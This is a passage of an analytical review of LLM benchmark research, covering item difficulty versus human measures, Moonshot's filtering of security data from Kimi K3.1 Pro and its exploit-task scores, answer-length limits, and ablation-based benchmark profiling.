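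Those losses could still come from something other than reasoning. As the maps of BIG-Bench Hard showed, models often prefer one answer. If most models lean towards "Yes", items whose correct answer is "No" will tend to fall in the harder bins. Training on those bins could teach a model to say "No" more often, which would lower its success on the easy items without changing its reasoning. Researchers could test this by balancing the correct answers within each bin. BIG-Bench Hard also combines many tasks, so its easy and hard bins probably contain different kinds of problem.

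Fine-tuning can also harm performance. When Kordi and colleagues trained models on the solutions supplied with MATH, a set of competition problems, every model got worse, so they had to use correct solutions that the models had written themselves. The bins were also small, with 117 items each for ARC and about 76 for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems about stories, so more training data might have produced broader gains.

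The study also compared the models' order of difficulty with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were weak. The highest were for answer length in MATH (0.56) and reasoning steps in GSM8K (0.49), but the correlations were negative for reasoning steps in MATH (−0.08) and answer length in MMLU-Pro (−0.28).

The hardest bin included a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the effects of dams was in the easiest bin. Kordi and colleagues checked the answer keys for samples from the hardest bins and found few errors. In GSM8K, they found five mislabelled questions, less than 4% of the bin.

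Kordi and colleagues conclude that models and people find different things difficult, but none of their measures is a human success rate. A question can have an eighth-grade label because schools teach the topic late, even if most eighth-graders find it easy. In MATH, they also used only problems from the hardest of the five official levels, so the range of difficulty was narrow. Their results are good evidence that grade levels and answer lengths are poor proxies for how difficult models find an item, but weaker evidence about whether people and models fail the same items.

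### Removing cyberattack data from training

The Chinese company Moonshot ran a larger training experiment in October 2026, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. It planned to let anyone download the model's parameters, so it tried to limit the model's ability to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot removed security-related material from the general training data and the later reinforcement learning tasks, but kept ordinary programming tasks.

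Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to find a way to run code of its choice on the target. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

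Despite the removal, the released model kept 83% of the gain over K3 in percentage points, or 73% in log odds, which allow for the ceiling at 100%. This suggests that writing exploits depends largely on skills that a model can also learn from ordinary programming, such as understanding unfamiliar code, testing ideas and recovering from mistakes.

The 9.5-point difference is less certain than it looks. Constantin also reports a score of 85.7% for a rival model from DeepSeek, and the four scores match solving 19, 18, 17 and 7 tasks out of 21. The test could have more tasks, but if it has 21, the removal lowered the model's score by only two tasks, which could easily be chance. The ten-task gap between K3 and the released model would be much harder to explain by chance.

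K3 is an imperfect comparison, however. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of areas, so better tool use or greater persistence could account for much of the gain. Both versions of K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so the removal would not have erased what K3 had already learned about security. The remaining ordinary programming data also included material useful for writing exploits, such as how programs manage memory.

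To separate general skill from specific skill, Moonshot would also need to compare the two versions of K3.1 Pro on ordinary programming. If removing the data lowered both scores by the same amount, the filtered version might be slightly weaker overall. If only the hacking score fell, the unfiltered version probably learned something specific to hacking from that data. Training several copies of each version would show how much the scores vary by chance.

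### Limiting the length of answers

An item can also look hard because a model reaches a length limit before it finishes answering. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA with seven limits on answer length, from 64 to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They counted an answer as wrong if the limit cut it off.

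The token limit changed which model scored highest on GSM8K. At 256 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B led with 62%, while Qwen-3 32B solved 8%. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led with 95%, while Qwen-3 solved 92% and Llama 78%. With a low limit, the items measured how concisely a model could reason as well as whether it could solve the problem.

The average overlap of solved items between two models on GSM8K rose from 0.048 at 64 tokens to 0.741 at 4,096. Most of this rise comes from the models solving more items, so it isn't strong evidence of convergence. The table compares the actual overlap with the overlap expected by chance and under perfect nesting.

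| Limit in tokens | Actual overlap | Overlap by chance | Overlap if nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 4,096 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

At both 256 and 4,096 tokens, the actual overlap is about a third of the way from chance to perfect nesting. The extra tokens made the models much more accurate but, after allowing for accuracy, barely changed how much the sets of items they solved overlapped. The 64-token figure is of little use because no model solved more than about 21 of the 1,319 problems.

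On GPQA, the models still seemed to complement one another at the highest limit. The best model, GPT-OSS, answered 51.0% of questions correctly, while at least one of the four models was right on 78.8%. Guedes de Souza and Panisson take this 27.8-point gap as a sign that the models solve very different questions.

Guessing could explain most of the gap, because GPQA questions have only four options. If the two Llama models had guessed at random on the 49% of questions that GPT-OSS missed, at least one of them would have been right on 44% of those, which would add 21 points. The limit was still too low for Qwen-3, which failed to finish on 60% of the questions. All four models finished on only 71 questions, and GPT-OSS was right on 86% of these, so the other three could have added at most 14 points. Those 71 questions were probably easier than the rest, so they don't show what the gap would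 be on the whole test if every model could finish.

Attempt noise also affects the results, even at a temperature of zero. Guedes de Souza and Panisson used that setting and ran each model once per item and token limit. The prompts didn't mention the limit, which only cuts off the text, so a fully deterministic model that finished an answer within 512 tokens would write the same answer with a limit of 4,096. But they found 1,193 cases in which a model finished a correct answer at one limit and a wrong answer at a higher one.

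They call this overthinking, but a higher limit can't make a model think longer about an answer it would have finished under the lower one. The changes more likely came from the systems that ran the models. Llama 3 8B, which ran on three different companies' servers, accounted for 60% of the cases. Noise would also explain why only 6% to 14% of the affected items, depending on the benchmark, were affected in more than one model.

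The noise was large enough to matter, as Llama 3 8B lost a correct answer in this way on 19% of GPQA questions. The study shows that a short limit can change the ranking of models, but without repeat runs at each limit, it doesn't show that the models have different abilities when the limit is long enough.

### Disabling parts of a model

Researchers can also disable some of a trained model's parameters, which is called ablation, and see which scores fall. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) proposes using ablation to work out which abilities a benchmark depends on. It defines ten abilities, drawing on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which includes fluid reasoning and working memory. It then disables the parameters associated with each ability and measures how far scores fall on different benchmarks.

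For example, suppose a model scores 80% on arithmetic questions and 70% on questions about wine. Disabling one set of parameters lowers arithmetic to 40% and leaves wine unchanged, while disabling another lowers wine to 35% and leaves arithmetic unchanged. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation when they see it in patients with different brain injuries. The pattern is good evidence that the two subjects depend on at least partly separate mechanisms. Damage to arithmetic alone would be less convincing, because arithmetic might be easier to disrupt. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen parameters would be a useful control.

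If disabling a set of parameters lowers the scores on both benchmarks, those parameters may support a shared ability, but they may also do something more basic. For example, a model that can no longer write a valid option letter will fail every multiple-choice benchmark. Even parameters labelled "reasoning" may include some that control the choice of letter, if researchers found them using multiple-choice questions. Researchers can also miss a shared ability when other parameters can do the same job, because disabling one set may then barely lower the scores.

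Ablation can help distinguish mutualism from a common cause, which is hard to do with correlations. If memory and language helped each other develop during training but now work separately, disabling the parameters for memory should leave language mostly intact. If both still depend on a common mechanism, disabling it should damage both. The result is less clear if the model also uses memory to answer language questions.

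Even a convincing ablation doesn't show why some models score higher than others. Disabling the parameters a model uses to read English would ruin its scores on nearly every English benchmark. But if all the models being compared read English equally well, reading can't explain why the benchmarks rank them in the same order.
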